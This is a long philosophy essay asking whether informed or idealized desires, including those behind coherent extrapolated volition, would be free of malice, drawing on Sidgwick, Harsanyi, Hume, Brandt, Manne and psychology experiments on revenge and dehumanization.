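# Whether idealized desires and extrapolated volition are free of malice

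## Malicious wants and the idea of an idealized desire

Many theories in moral philosophy tie what is good for a person to what that person wants. Most defenders of these theories mean what the person would want after some imagined improvement, such as more facts, better reasoning or fewer conflicts among their aims, rather than what the person wants today. Philosophers usually call such an improvement *idealization* when they treat the resulting desires as authoritative. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an advanced AI should act on, extends the idea from one person to all of humanity.

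People also want bad things for each other. A man who hates his neighbour may want the neighbour's business to fail, and anyone who ties value to desire has to decide how to treat that wish. Defenders of idealization have an attractive answer, which is that hatred depends on ignorance and confusion, so an idealized version of the man would no longer feel it. Whether that is true depends on what the idealization involves and what sort of wish he started with.

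### What makes a want malicious

A *malicious want* is a desire for another person's harm that someone holds for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. A *derived want* is one that a person holds only because he believes it will lead to something else he wants. A burglar who wants the night watchman unconscious so that he can get into a building has a derived want, because he would lose interest in the watchman if he found an unguarded door. A rough test for malice is whether the person would still desire the harm if he stopped believing it would lead to anything else he wanted.

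Arthur Schopenhauer built his account of vice on the distinction between egoism and malice, as Hassan (2025) explains in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*. For Schopenhauer, egoism is the desire for one's own well-being, and malice is the desire for another's misfortune. The extreme egoist's maxim is to help no one and to harm everyone if it brings an advantage. The malicious person's maxim is to harm everyone as far as he can, whether or not he gains by it. Hassan illustrates the difference with the film *Reservoir Dogs*, in which two robbers are ready to kill anyone who stands between them and the exit, while a third tortures a captive policeman and tells him that he is not after information. The third man's killings have already wrecked the robbery and put him in danger. Malice therefore differs from extreme selfishness, since a malicious person may badly damage his own interests. It also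 differs from indifference, since an indifferent person would make no effort either to cause a stranger's suffering or to prevent it.

One might object that the torturer is after his own pleasure, like any other egoist. Hassan answers with an argument that Joseph Butler made about kindness in the eighteenth century. Helping a friend pleases me only if I already care how the friend fares, and in the same way another man's pain can please the torturer only if he already wants that pain. The economist John Harsanyi similarly argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) that sports fans enjoy a victory only because they wanted their team to win. The argument shows that pleasure can depend on a prior desire, but not that it always does. Perhaps some people find screams pleasant in the way that most people find sugar pleasant, with no prior interest in anyone's pain. They would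 want harm only as a means to that pleasure, so a convincing recording would satisfy them just as well.

Malicious wants in the strict sense do seem to exist. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought malevolent feelings as natural to human beings as benevolent ones. In his view, people come to love those who give them pleasure, and by the same mechanism they come to dislike those who hurt them, including a rival who merely got there first. Some experimental economists have looked for such wants in games played for money. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes "money burning" and "vendetta" games in which players show a willingness to make others worse off at a cost to themselves, and it distinguishes this from punishing people who break a norm. Plain greed can't explain why players would give up money to harm others, but this does not quite establish malice, because a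 player who burns a rival's money may only want to finish ahead and may be using the harm as a means to that.

A derived want can also become malicious over a person's life. Harsanyi gives the innocent example of an engineering student who learns mathematics as a tool and ends up loving it for itself. He calls this process transmutation, and nothing about it makes good desires more likely than malicious ones. A soldier may at first want the enemy dead so that he can go home, and after some years want them dead for its own sake.

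### Four people who want harm

The *misinformed hater* hates a group because of a false belief about it. He thinks families from the next valley poisoned his village's well, though nobody did, and he wants them to suffer, not merely to keep away from the water.

The *avenger* wants a particular man to suffer for a wrong he did to her. She has her facts right, and she is not seeking deterrence or compensation.

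The *sadist* enjoys other people's suffering for its own sake. He isn't motivated by a grievance against his victims or a belief about them, and he would turn down a harmless imitation of their suffering.

The *fanatic* believes that certain people, such as heretics, deserve to suffer, and he wants them to get what they deserve. He may never have met a heretic, and the thought of their pain may give him no pleasure.

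The same improvement may affect these four wants differently because they rest on different things. The hater's want rests on a factual mistake, and the avenger's on a true belief about the past. The sadist's want requires only the belief that someone is suffering. The fanatic's rests on a moral belief, and philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs can be mistaken in the way factual beliefs can.

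Aristotle's *Rhetoric* distinguishes anger from hatred. Anger is always directed at an individual, whereas people can hate a whole class, such as thieves or informers. Anger hurts the person who feels it, fades with time and can give way to pity, and hatred does none of these. The angry man wants the offender to feel something in return for what he did, while the hater wants him not to exist and does not care whether he feels anything. Aristotle defines anger as a painful impulse to conspicuous revenge for an unjustified slight, so the avenger wants something fairly specific. In his example, Odysseus would not have counted himself avenged unless the Cyclops knew who had blinded him and for what. An avenger whose enemy loses his sight in an accident has therefore not got what she wanted.

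On this picture the avenger looks easier to sway than the hater. But Aristotle was advising orators on how to stir and calm a crowd, and his contrast is a generalization about typical people that allows exceptions. He also remarks that we may hate people merely because of what we take their character to be, and a hater can be mistaken about that.

Adrian Piper gives a narrower definition of the sadist than the one above. In *The Problem of Moral Motivation*, a chapter of her *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, she reserves the word for someone who takes satisfaction both in the suffering and in causing it, and calls a person who only enjoys watching it spiteful. Both have malicious wants, but the difference matters when someone proposes to satisfy the sadist with little added harm, since a spectator might settle for misfortunes that would have happened anyway.

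The four wants may not all be plain defects that any improvement should remove. Sidgwick says that malevolent affection, the desire "however aroused" to inflict pain or harm on another sentient being, is the only motive, if any, that people commonly judge bad in itself. But he adds that common sense does not condemn even this absolutely, because it recognizes legitimate resentment and righteous indignation. Some moralists try to defend the avenger by approving her impulse to punish while forbidding her to look forward to the pleasure of it. Sidgwick doubts that people who feel strong resentment can keep the two apart, and he notes the view that society needs people to take a hearty satisfaction in the punishment of serious criminals. The avenger and the fanatic would both agree with that view, and neither regards their want as a lapse.

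### From actual desire to informed desire

Philosophers turned to idealized desires because people often want things that do them no good, not because some wants are malicious. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. People can also fail to want things that would be good for them, as with someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after one taste. In both cases, the person's *informed desires*, meaning what they would want if they had the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning, are a more plausible guide to what is good for them.

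Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who let people acquainted with two pleasures judge between them. Sidgwick developed it more carefully. He begins with people who want what they know is bad for them, such as the man who seeks "the gratification of revenge" although his true interest lies in reconciliation. This man foresees the bad effects but doesn't feel them in advance, so they influence his desire too little. Sidgwick first considers defining a man's good as whatever he would seek if he could foresee and fully imagine the consequences. He finds this insufficient because some conduct changes what a man wants, and a man coarsened by it may never regret it. He therefore defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would *now* want if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to him.

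Sidgwick says that this formula consists entirely of actual or hypothetical facts and brings in no separate judgment of value, so it does not rule out malicious desires on moral grounds. His revenge example also considers only the avenger's own good. Revenge is bad for the man because he would do better by reconciling. If he had nothing to gain from reconciling, the example would give him no reason to stop, and his victim's pain counts only as something he wants.

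Sidgwick calls this formula intelligible and admissible, but thinks it closer to common sense to say that the desire for one's own good carries a dictate of reason. He therefore interprets a man's ultimate good as what the man would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and only his own existence counted. This version no longer rests on facts alone, but it still leaves out the victim. Sidgwick brings in equal concern for everyone only when he defines what is good without reference to any particular person.

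Later writers kept the idea of a better informed chooser but changed how they defined the choice. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), looked to the plan of life a person would choose after carefully reflecting on the relevant facts. Richard Brandt (1979) asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to such facts, and Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for his actual self. Sobel thinks the whole tradition adds information simply to give people a more accurate idea of what their options would be like. That is a good reason to trust the informed bride over the uninformed one, though it is not obviously a reason to expect an informed sadist to be kind.

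### Harsanyi's correction and Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi openly addresses the difficulty in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), where he defends a utilitarianism based on preferences. He starts from preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the final criterion of what is good for that person. But a person's *manifest* preferences, the ones shown in behaviour, may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Harsanyi therefore argues that only *true* preferences should count towards social utility, the total that a utilitarian tries to maximise. These are the preferences a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. By 1992 Harsanyi had renamed them informed preferences.

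After correcting preferences, Harsanyi excludes some of them from the sum altogether, even though he writes that they "may very well be" true preferences under his definition. He names sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

A utilitarian has an obvious reason to exclude malicious preferences. Suppose that a thousand people would each gain one unit of utility from watching a man's public humiliation, and that he would lose five hundred. Counting their gains would favour the humiliation by five hundred units. Harsanyi instead justifies the exclusion by saying that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige me to help him hurt another out of ill will. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered.

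If the correction removed every malicious want, nobody would have a true preference for another's suffering, and the exclusion would have nothing to exclude. Harsanyi applies the exclusion to preferences that have passed his test, not to ones that we have failed to test properly. The text therefore does not support reading it as a practical safeguard, needed because we rarely know what anyone's true preferences are.

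This concession from a supporter of idealization is not a proof by itself, since Harsanyi describes no fully informed sadist and says only "may very well be". But his 1992 paper does give an argument. Harsanyi points out that correct information is the same for everyone, so if two people's informed preferences differ, the difference must come from their personal attitudes, which inborn drives, experience and social influence have shaped. He thinks that once people have all the facts, drives rather than reason set the direction of their desires. That account does not guarantee that everyone's drives will lead them to want what is good for others. Harsanyi also requires preferences to be genuine, which excludes compulsions and self-deception. This would rule out a man's compulsion to hurt people if he disowns it, but not the desires of a sadist who is content to be one.

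Harsanyi's exclusion has gaps of its own. He lists bad motives but gives no test for what belongs on the list. He mentions Leonard Nelson, a German philosopher who held that we need respect only legitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson never found a clear criterion of legitimacy. Other utilitarians did not adopt the exclusion, and Harsanyi cites J. J. C. Smart in a footnote for the contrary view. The exclusion also applies only to the social sum, so it does not settle whether the sadist himself is better off when he gets what he wants. Michael Slote has argued that sadistic pleasures may be personal goods even though morality forbids them. Piper replies that satisfying sadistic desires always damages the sadist, because each act of cruelty hardens him further. If she is right, information about that damage might give him a reason to stop, but the reason would be self-interested, like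 Sidgwick's case for reconciliation.

### Four things that can happen to a malicious want

Suppose one of the four people undergoes some part of idealization. The want may be *removed*, so that the person no longer desires the harm, or *weakened*, so that the person desires it less strongly. It may be *unchanged*. Or it may become *better informed*, so that the person wants the harm as much as ever but knows more accurately whom to hurt and how. An avenger who learns where her enemy lives and what he fears most has a better informed want, and she is better able to harm him.

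Some cases in which idealization seems to remove malice do not count. When the burglar finds the unguarded door, he loses his desire to harm, but he wanted the harm only as a means to something else, so its loss tells us nothing about malice. Nor is a want weakened just because other considerations outweigh it. Sidgwick's man may decide that the consequences of revenge would be too bad for him and still want it as much as before, in which case he will still want it when those consequences become less severe.

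Schopenhauer would have predicted the last two results in almost every case. He held that a malicious man can no more change his malice than a snake can change its venom, although, as Hassan explains, better reasoning about means and greater self-knowledge can change how he behaves. This prediction rests on a general theory that character is inborn, so someone who rejects the theory need not accept the prediction. The hopeful prediction that improvement removes malice needs just as much support. Facts, vivid imagination, coherence and the advice of a wiser self each affect a person differently, so each has to be tested separately on the hater, the avenger, the sadist and the fanatic to see which of the four results it produces.

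## Correcting the false beliefs behind hatred

The simplest way to improve a person's desires is to replace his false beliefs with true ones. Every version of idealization includes this step, and it has a good chance of removing some malice. For example, a man might hate the families in the next valley because he blames them for a poisoning that never happened. It seems natural to expect his hatred to end when he finds out.

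David Hume's account of the passions in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, explains why correcting a false belief should end the hatred based on it. He held that a passion conflicts with reason only when someone feels it because he supposes that something exists which does not, or when he chooses means that will not get him what he wants. Once he sees the mistake, Hume thought, the passion gives way "without any opposition". In Hume's example, someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent stops longing for it once he is convinced that it doesn't.

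A mistake about means affects only derived wants, which a person has because they serve some other want. The hater is mistaken about what the families did. He wants their suffering for its own sake, but only because he thinks they are guilty. A want can therefore be malicious in the strict sense and still depend on a belief, so better information can sometimes remove real malice.

Hume did not think that correcting false beliefs would always remove hatred. He held that reason can't condemn a passion, however terrible its object, unless it rests on a false belief about what exists or about how to achieve an end. One of his examples is resentment. He says that when someone injures him, he often wants that person to suffer, apart from any pleasure or advantage to himself. He even lists a calmer form of resentment among the instincts implanted in human nature, next to benevolence and kindness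 to children. Resentment still requires him to believe that the other person injured him, but that belief may be true.

### Splitting a wish into two parts

Suppose we could measure the strength of a wish to harm someone on a scale from 0 to 100. Let *p* be the probability that the person gives to some belief about the victim, and let *s* be the stake, meaning the strength that the belief would add if he were certain of it. Let *r* be the remainder, which he would still feel if he gave up the belief completely. Then:

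strength = *p* × *s* + *r*

The hater is 90 per cent sure that the families poisoned the well. Certainty would add 80 points to the strength of his wish, so his current belief adds 0.9 × 80 = 72. He also has 8 points of dislike that have nothing to do with the well, which brings the total to 80. When he learns that nobody poisoned anything, the probability *p* that he assigns to the poisoning falls to zero, and only the 8 points remain.

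The avenger is certain, correctly, that a particular man wronged her. With a stake of 70 and a remainder of 10, her wish also has a strength of 80, and learning the truth does not change it. If she had been only 60 per cent sure that she had the right man, her wish would have started at 52, and learning the truth would have raised it to 80.

| Person | Probability before | Stake | Remainder | Strength before | Strength after |
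|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed hater | 0.9 | 80 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Avenger who is certain | 1.0 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Avenger who has doubts | 0.6 | 70 | 10 | 52 | 80 |

Correction moves a belief towards the truth, and the truth may be worse than the person had thought.

Real wishes usually depend on several interacting beliefs. An avenger might be right that a man ruined her but wrong that he meant to, and learning that it was an accident could weaken her wish for revenge as much as learning that someone else did it. The size of the remainder also depends on the person's history. Hatred that began with the well can become a habit, much as Harsanyi's engineering student came to love mathematics for itself, and a man who has hated his neighbours for thirty years may have a remainder of 50. Hume's prediction that the passion gives way at once fits only someone whose remainder is close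 to zero. Brandt's test instead repeats the facts many times and vividly.

### What people expect from revenge

The avenger is right about the past, but she may be wrong about how revenge will feel. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert studied this in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), using a game played for small sums of money. Each of 48 students believed they were playing with three other people, but a computer program controlled the other players. In every round the players could put money into a common pot, and the experimenters added 40 per cent and divided the total equally among all the players. A player who kept his money while the others contributed earned the most. One of the simulated players urged everybody to contribute and then stopped contributing. She finished with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51.

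Some students then had a chance to fine the other players, paying five cents for every fifteen cents they took away. Fourteen of the fifteen fined the cheat. On a seven-point mood scale, these fifteen averaged 3.52, whereas students who never heard about fines averaged 4.79. Ten minutes after the game, the punishers were also thinking about the cheat more. Yet every one of them said they would have felt worse without the chance to punish.

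A separate group, who only predicted how they would feel if they could punish, gave an average of 4.53. They expected to feel better than the punishers actually did, but no better than the students who had no chance to punish. In a second study, 98 students were therefore asked to imagine the game and predict their mood with and without punishment. They expected 2.36 if nobody punished the cheat, 4.33 if they did it themselves and 4.76 if another player did. In a third study, 75 students played or made predictions, and the real punishers again had the worst mood, at 3.74. Students who saw another player impose the fine averaged 4.33, which did not differ significantly from the 4.58 of those who saw no punishment.

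These experiments used groups of about fifteen people who had lost small sums to a stranger, so they are weak evidence about anyone with a serious grievance. Eadeh, Peak and Lambert later used several measures of feeling in *The bittersweet taste of revenge* (2017) and concluded that revenge can have both negative and positive emotional effects. An avenger who expects some satisfaction may therefore be right, even if she overlooks the bad feelings that come with it.

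Carlsmith and colleagues did not test whether people still want revenge once they know that it tends to make them feel worse. The closest evidence is an earlier experiment by Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips. Angry participants who believed that aggression relieves anger behaved more aggressively than those who did not, but this difference disappeared when participants thought they had taken a pill that would freeze their mood. The believers had apparently been using aggression to feel better, and they gave up the extra aggression when they thought it could no longer work. But this result only concerns the difference between believers and non-believers. It gives no reason to think that people want to retaliate only when they expect relief.

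A wish to hurt someone in order to feel better is a derived want. Many real people probably have this want alongside a malicious one, and learning about the emotional harm to themselves could remove it. The avenger in the test case wants the man to suffer for what he did, so she can accept all the findings of these studies and want his suffering just as much, though the emotional harm to herself might outweigh that want.

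The psychologist Michael McCullough argues instead, in *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015), that revenge is for deterrence, and he hopes that institutions could satisfy the desire in some other way. But Carlsmith and colleagues cite research in which people who judged offences against others cared mainly about giving offenders what they deserved and showed little sign of trying to deter anyone. Both could be right, because deterrence may explain why people have vengeful feelings even if it isn't what they have in mind when they want revenge. In that case, telling an avenger that her enemy can't hurt anyone again would not correct any belief that her desire depends on.

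### Seeing victims as less than human

The hater's belief about the well is a mistake about one event. Some philosophers think that much cruelty stems from a more general mistake, the failure to see victims as fully human. If these philosophers are right, correcting false beliefs could do far more than end rumours, because any well-informed person would know that the victims are human.

Kate Manne (2016), in *Humanism*, sets out this view to criticize it. Its defenders say that we can recognize other people as beings with minds and relationships like our own, and that this recognition strongly disposes us to treat them decently, because we empathize with them. They conclude that people who commit atrocities must usually suppress this recognition. David Livingstone Smith, for example, argues that people overcome their reluctance to kill by picturing other ethnic groups as animals. Defenders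 also cite George Orwell, who did not shoot at an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran, and Orwell saw him as a "fellow-creature" and no longer felt like shooting.

Manne accepts that people can recognize each other's humanity and that, other things being equal, this tends to encourage kindness. But she objects that it also makes hostility possible. A fellow human being can be a friend or a spouse, but also a rival, a traitor or an enemy plotting against us. The desire to defeat or punish such a person may outweigh any sympathy, or even cancel it. She also explains Orwell's reluctance differently, arguing that he pitied the soldier for looking ridiculous and stopped seeing him as a serious opponent.

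One of Manne's examples is Elliot Rodger, who carried out the 2014 massacre in Isla Vista, California. He said he would punish women for preferring other men to him. He plainly thought that these women had preferences and could love someone, and he hated them for not choosing him. Manne also discusses the Soviet soldiers who raped at least two million German women after a propaganda pamphlet distributed to more than a million soldiers had declared that Germans were not human beings. Mass rape is typically vindictive and domineering, which makes sense if the attacker recognizes the victim as a person. Manne suspects that the soldiers never believed the propaganda very deeply. *humanist feminism and dehumanization* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, similarly argues from cases of wartime sexual violence that deliberately thwarting someone's interests requires seeing that she has them.

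Manne's cases don't rule out a mixed state of mind. Smith maintains against her that dehumanization is real, and that perpetrators can see their victims as human and subhuman at once, with a human appearance and the essence of a dangerous animal. In *Misogynistic dehumanization*, Melo Lopes similarly claims that women appear in misogyny both as human and as inhuman, contaminating threats. If either is right, the perpetrator still has a false belief to correct, namely that his victim is dangerous. Telling him that she has thoughts and feelings wouldn't help, because he already knows that.

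*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) tested the dispute in five online experiments with American participants. It defined dehumanization narrowly, as failing to see that someone has a mind that can plan, feel pain and have emotions. It distinguished instrumental violence, in which people harm a victim to get something else and do not particularly want the harm, from moral violence, in which they want to harm the victim because they think he deserves it. In this report's terms, instrumental violence expresses a derived want, while the avenger and the fanatic would commit moral violence.

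In the first experiment, 187 people answered questions about their support for harmful practices and the mental capacities of the victims. People who saw less humanity in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments (the correlation between perceived humanity and support was −0.39). Support for executing murderers or killing enemy soldiers in war had almost no relation to how human they seemed (−0.01). In the second experiment, 101 people answered questions about drone strikes. Those who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians approved more of strikes that also killed civilians (−0.34), but support for strikes on ISIS terrorists had no significant relation to how human the terrorists seemed.

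Correlations can't show causation, so the third experiment varied the description of the victim. On a scale from 1 to 7, 363 people rated how willing they would be to break a stranger's thumb. Some read only that he was a man, and others read that he was called John, was 29 and was imaginative but insecure. When the reward was two million dollars, willingness averaged 4.64 for the anonymous man and 3.90 for John. When the reason was that the victim recruited poor young women into prostitution, it averaged 4.04 for the anonymous man and 4.13 for John, so the humanizing details made no detectable difference there.

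That contrast is less secure than it looks. The direct test of whether the description mattered more for money than for punishment gave a *p*-value of 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The thumb-breaking was also hypothetical. In the contrast's favour, FORRT's atlas of replications records one attempt to repeat work from this paper and lists it as successful. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) ran it as part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, a project in which only 54 per cent of studies replicated and effects averaged 45 per cent of their original size. Fincher and colleagues objected that the definition of dehumanization was too narrow. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018), in their *Reply to Fincher et al.*, defended the narrow definition and said that their critics agreed with them about how seeing a victim's mind affects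 each type of violence.

If the pattern holds, people who learn that their victims have full human minds become less willing to harm them for gain, but no less willing to punish them. Correcting their belief would then mostly reduce harm that was never malicious. The hater also thinks that his victims deserve to suffer, so he needs to learn that the families are innocent, not that they are human. An avenger may even need her enemy to have a full human mind, as Odysseus needed the Cyclops to know who had blinded him. However, none of these experiments taught people what a victim's suffering is like, which is different from knowing that the victim suffers.

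### When hatred produces the belief

Hume explains how beliefs give rise to passions, but passions can also change beliefs. In their fourth experiment, Rai and colleagues asked some of 352 participants to imagine pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for ten dollars. These participants rated the stranger as less human (3.91) than did participants who did not imagine hurting him (4.46). A fifth experiment, with 362 people, described the stranger as asleep, which makes people attribute less of a mind to him. Participants who imagined pricking an evil sleeper as a punishment rated him as more human (3.60) than did those who only read about him (2.98). In both experiments, imagining the harm seems to have changed people's beliefs about the victim to suit their reason for harming him.

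Manne finds something similar in a story told by the philosopher Raimond Gaita. A woman who had recently lost a child was watching a documentary about the Vietnam War, and leaned forward when a Vietnamese mother began to talk about losing hers. Then she leaned back and said that it was different for them, because they could simply have more. Gaita thinks she really believed that the Vietnamese could not grieve as deeply as she did. Manne suggests she may have been protecting herself from guilt or overwhelming compassion. If so, the woman already half knew the truth, and hearing it might only have made her look for another way to avoid it.

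The same could happen to the hater after someone corrects his belief about the well. He still has 8 points of dislike, which make him quick to believe that the families cheat at the market. If he gives this new belief a probability of 0.7 and it carries a stake of 50, his wish rises back to 0.7 × 50 + 8 = 43, which is more than half of his original hatred.

This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to argue real people out of hatred one rumour at a time. It is less serious for idealization, at least in versions that correct every relevant false belief at once, because the hater would have no false belief left to fall back on. He could still look for reasons to hate the families in what they really did.

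### True grievances and better means

Suppose he discovers that, in a dry year before he was born, the families knowingly diverted the stream that fed his village. He is now certain of this, and the belief has a stake of 40, so his wish has a strength of 48. Further correction can't remove the belief, because it is true. With full information, he might also learn that the families once sheltered his grandparents, which could lower the figure again. Whether he ends up hating them more or less depends on what happened between the two villages.

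In *The Justification of Hate* (1942), which Manne quotes, the Soviet propagandist Ilya Ehrenburg claimed that Soviet people at first saw the invading Germans as ordinary human beings in different uniforms, and that their hatred was "born of suffering". A propagandist is not a reliable witness to what a whole people felt, and he mixed the claim with falsehoods about wolves and monsters. But the invasion and the suffering were real, so a reader who rejected the falsehoods would still have had reasons for hatred. True beliefs can also feed envy. Manne cites the historian Antony Beevor, who describes how Soviet soldiers in Berlin were enraged to find that the Germans lived far more comfortably than the soldiers had ever dreamed of living, and destroyed their pillows and mattresses.

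Facts can also make a malicious desire more effective. When Hume's reasoner learns that his chosen means won't work, he stops wanting to use them, but he keeps the end and can look for better means. The research on revenge could help an avenger who has held back because she fears how she would feel afterwards. In the third study by Carlsmith and colleagues, only watching the punishment did not significantly worsen people's mood, which she could take as a reason to have someone else carry out her revenge.

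## Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy: exposing a desire to vivid facts

A man who has hated his neighbours for thirty years may go on disliking them after he learns the truth about the well, and on Hume's account his dislike is then not contrary to reason. The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought that the facts could still change such a man if he went over them often and vividly enough. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called this procedure *cognitive psychotherapy* and defined a desire as rational if it would survive the procedure and irrational otherwise.

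Brandt's procedure doesn't require a therapist. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt looked at clinical methods for changing behaviour and kept only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. The test is also hypothetical, so a desire can be irrational even if nobody goes through the sessions that would destroy it.

### What the person has to do

The person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, explains that this information must be both available and relevant. It is available if the science of the day accepts it or public evidence supports it, and relevant if it would affect the person's desires if he were thinking about it. Brandt therefore doesn't require omniscience. If all the evidence about the well has been lost, the hater may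 keep his false belief and his hatred with it.

According to Sennett, Brandt also bars the sessions from using a speaker's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could bring someone else's values into the result. Suppose a sadist gives up cruelty because a priest he reveres tells him it is wicked. Brandt would not count this change as evidence that his desire to be cruel was irrational. Critics of John Rawls had complained that he built liberal values into the situation from which his imagined citizens choose principles of justice, and Brandt wanted his test to avoid that objection.

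The test applies to what Brandt calls *intrinsic* desires. In an early definition that Sennett quotes, a desire is intrinsic if it would persist while the person wasn't thinking about the likely consequences or anything else outside the concept of the thing desired. The sadist's desire clearly qualifies. The hater's is less clear, because if he stops thinking about the well, he may find that he no longer wants the families to suffer. In that case, he intrinsically wants whoever poisoned the well to suffer, and wrongly believes that the families did it.

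Nobody can think about every relevant fact at once. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book as her discussion of sadism, Piper quotes Brandt's admission that people inevitably fall short of ideal rationality because their minds are finite. Brandt advises people to picture the possible outcomes as vividly and as equally as they can.

### How a desire for harm could fade

Brandt expects repetition to work because he thinks people learn most of their desires through association. In classical conditioning, as Piper describes it, something neutral comes to attract a person because it has regularly accompanied something pleasant. In direct conditioning, the thought of something pleasant becomes unpleasant because that thought has repeatedly accompanied something unpleasant. People also generalize, so someone who has learned to like one thing will like similar things, and will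 like them more the closer they resemble it.

A boy could learn cruelty in this way. His older brothers cheer whenever he torments a certain classmate. At first he enjoys only the cheering, but after a year he enjoys the tormenting itself, and he begins to look for other children who resemble that classmate.

Piper lists three ways in which Brandt thinks people can also unlearn desires. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the original pleasure. In inhibition, the pleasure stops coming, and the attraction fades after enough disappointments. In discrimination, which matters most to Brandt's argument, the person reminds himself how the thing he likes differs from the things he has been confusing it with. The grown boy could remind himself that his brothers have moved away, that nobody will cheer, and that the stranger in front of him is not the classmate.

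The finding that revenge can leave people feeling worse could also weaken the desire for revenge through counterconditioning. If a person imagines feeling bad afterwards each time she imagines taking revenge, she may come to associate the two, and the thought of revenge may begin to repel her. Brandt forbids extrinsic punishments, but a true fact about how she would feel after taking revenge doesn't count as one.

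### Mistaken desires

Brandt describes four kinds of desire that he thinks this treatment would weaken or remove, and malicious desires can be of any of these kinds. Some desires rest on false beliefs, as the hater's does.

Other desires come from advertising or the surrounding culture, not from any experience of their object. Piper gives the example of someone who dislikes a low-prestige job that he might enjoy. The fanatic who has never met a heretic may have acquired his wish similarly, from sermons. Brandt's rules exclude evaluative language, so no one may tell him that heretics deserve no punishment, and the sessions can only give him facts about how heretics live and what they do.

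A third kind arises when someone generalizes from an untypical example. Someone once bitten by a dog may assume that all dogs are likely to bite. A woman once robbed by a man with a northern accent may want northerners in general to suffer, and she could counter this wish by calling to mind the many northerners who have never robbed anyone.

Severe deprivation in childhood produces the fourth kind. Piper mentions people who crave power because they were powerless as children, and doubts that thinking about the origin of such a desire would remove it. Someone who grew up poor may reflect on his early poverty and want wealth even more, because it proves how far he has come, or the desire may be too deeply embedded in his character to change. Similarly, a man whom older boys humiliated every day might now want to see his subordinates humiliated, and vividly remembering what the boys did may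 make him enjoy being in charge even more.

### Two sadists and two avengers

A simple rule shows what repetition would do to two men who both enjoy other people's suffering. Brandt gives no such formula, but psychologists who study conditioning use rules of this kind. Let the strength of the desire run from 0 to 100, and let *P* be the pleasure that the thought of the cruelty now brings, on the same scale. Suppose that each session closes a fifth of the gap between the two:

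new strength = old strength + 0.2 × (*P* − old strength)

The first man is the boy with the cheering brothers, now grown up. His desire has a strength of 80, but it still depends on the old association with applause. When he pictures both the cruelty and the silence that would follow it, the thought brings him no pleasure, so *P* is 0. His desire falls to 64 after one session, 51 after two, and below 9 after ten, so Brandt would call it irrational.

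The second man likes the suffering itself, and his desire never depended on applause. It also has a strength of 80, but vividly picturing someone in pain gives him a pleasure of 90. His desire rises to 82 after one session and 89 after ten, because the sessions meant to test it reward it with pleasure. Brandt would have to call this desire rational, although the two men want exactly the same thing.

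The sadist of the first section would turn down a harmless imitation of suffering, but that is a weak reason to think he would get nothing from a mental image. People commonly enjoy imagining a holiday or a promotion, even though they would never accept an imaginary one. A better objection is that pleasures grow stale with repetition. The second man may become bored with the scene he keeps picturing, but he would probably want a new victim or method before he lost interest in suffering altogether. And if boredom counted as failing the test, a person's love of a favourite song might fail too.

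People who want revenge differ in the same way. Suppose two women each want a former business partner to suffer for cheating them, and both are right about the facts. One learned as a child to answer her father's mockery with rage, and has reacted to every slight since then as though it came from him. If she reminds herself often enough that her partner is not her father, her wish may lose much of its force. The other woman's wish began only when her partner cheated her, so going back over its origin would just remind her of the fraud. Her wish would stay as strong as before, or grow stronger if she had begun to forget the details.

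Brandt knew that his test would count some desires as rational only because they are hard to extinguish. He writes that some likings may resist extinction because a person learned them so firmly at an early age, and that "by my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett adds the examples of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers and an alcoholic who has lost his family and job. If facts don't change these people's cravings, the cravings are rational in Brandt's sense. The same would be true of cruelty that a man learned at the age of three and can't unlearn.

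### Brandt on benevolence and selfishness

Brandt thought the test favours kindness in one respect, because a benevolent person would stay benevolent under it. As Piper reports the argument, children respond to other people's distress in their second year, supposedly before they could have learned to do so. Brandt concluded that sympathy is innate in humans and that a desire that appears so early resists extinction. He also expected a fully rational person's sympathy to extend further into the future and to respond more to rational than to irrational distress.

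This argument depends on how early and how firmly sympathy is established, so it would apply equally to malice if malice were established as early and as firmly. Two-year-olds also hit and bite. They may want to hurt someone only as a means of getting a toy back, but Hume counted resentment among the original instincts, alongside benevolence. If he was right, Brandt's reasoning implies that resentment resists extinction too. Piper points out that even benevolence survives cognitive psychotherapy only if the person already has it and exposure to the facts does not extinguish it. Benevolence could therefore be rational for one person and irrational for another.

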